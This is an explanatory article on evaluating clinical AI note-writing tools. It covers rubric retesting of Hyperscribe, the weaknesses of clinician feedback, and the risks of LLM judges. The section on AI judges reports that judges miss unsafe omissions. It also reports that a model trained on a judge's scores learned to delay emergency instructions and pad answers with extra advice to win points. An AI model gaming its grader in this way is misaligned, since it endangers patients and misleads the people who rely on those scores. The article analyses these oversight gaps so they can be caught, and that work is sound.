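*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example of retesting before each release. Hyperscribe, made by Canvas Medical, turns audio of a visit into entries in the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, listing what a good note should contain. Each new version of Hyperscribe writes ten notes per case, and a language model scores them against the rubrics.

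The median score was about 84% for the first four versions and about 95% for the next three. The jump coincided with updates to the underlying models. The developers' earlier changes to prompts and data formats had made almost no difference. This is a good reason to retest after every model update, since an update could also lower the score by as much. Retesting was fairly cheap, at about $3,600 per version, although building the test had taken clinicians 919 hours.

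The median is a poor guide to the worst notes. Even in the last three versions, about a quarter of the scores were 81% or lower. The team also kept a rubric only if, when using it, the language model scored the note a clinician had picked as best above the one picked as worst. Anything the model couldn't score reliably was likely to be left out of the test. Clinicians said treatment plans were especially hard to put into rubrics, and a mistake in a treatment plan can do a lot of harm.

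Canvas Medical, which funded the work and employs several of its authors, also collected 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Some comments led to fixes that the rubrics would never have prompted, such as a redesign of the pause and stop buttons. One clinician noticed that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

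Shah and colleagues take the shift in comments as evidence that their process works, but voluntary comments can't establish whether the improvement is real. Without a count of the visits or errors behind the comments, nobody can calculate an error rate. The share of error reports would also fall if the errors continued and more people sent praise. The published percentages would fit as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the early adopters who commented may be unusually engaged.

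Most importantly, clinicians can report only the errors they notice. If a clinician stops reading the drafts, she also stops reporting their errors, so the feedback looks better even though she is no longer checking. Neither the comments nor the rubric scores measured how many of Hyperscribe's errors clinicians corrected before signing.

### When another AI does the checking

Clinicians can't read everything that clinical AI writes. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Some teams therefore use an AI judge to grade the output against written criteria and refer doubtful cases to a clinician.

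A judge cannot refer failures it does not detect. Suppose a note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if her chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't mention follow-up instructions, it may pass the note, and no clinician will review it. Adding the criterion may not be enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. The judge in Chen and colleagues' study was harsher than physicians about harm, but judges can also be far more lenient. In one evaluation of advice on children's care, judges passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

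A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. If 5 notes in 100 are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the clinicians on 95% of notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. The hospital needs to know what share of unsafe notes the judge detects and to have clinicians review a random sample of the notes that pass.

The problem gets worse if developers use the judge's scores to improve the system. Suppose one version of a note-writing tool omits emergency instructions from 2% of notes and scores 91, while another omits them from 6% but writes more fluently and scores 94. A team that relies on a judge that doesn't detect the omissions will release the second version. If this happens with every update, the scores can keep rising while the notes get more dangerous. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a similar result in a study where researchers trained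 a model on a judge's scores. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. On physicians' criteria that had not been used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, on cases that were not used in development. Such cases lose their value once developers use the results to guide further changes. The same risk applies to the 823 cases on which Hyperscribe's team compared all seven versions, and to any stress test that a hospital shares with its supplier.

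The judge can change as well. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a hospital's error count jumps, the hospital should have the judge regrade a set of old notes that clinicians have already labelled. If the grades differ from before, the judge has changed, and the tool may have changed too. If they don't, clinicians should review a random sample of new notes, because the tool may have got worse or the hospital may be seeing different patients.
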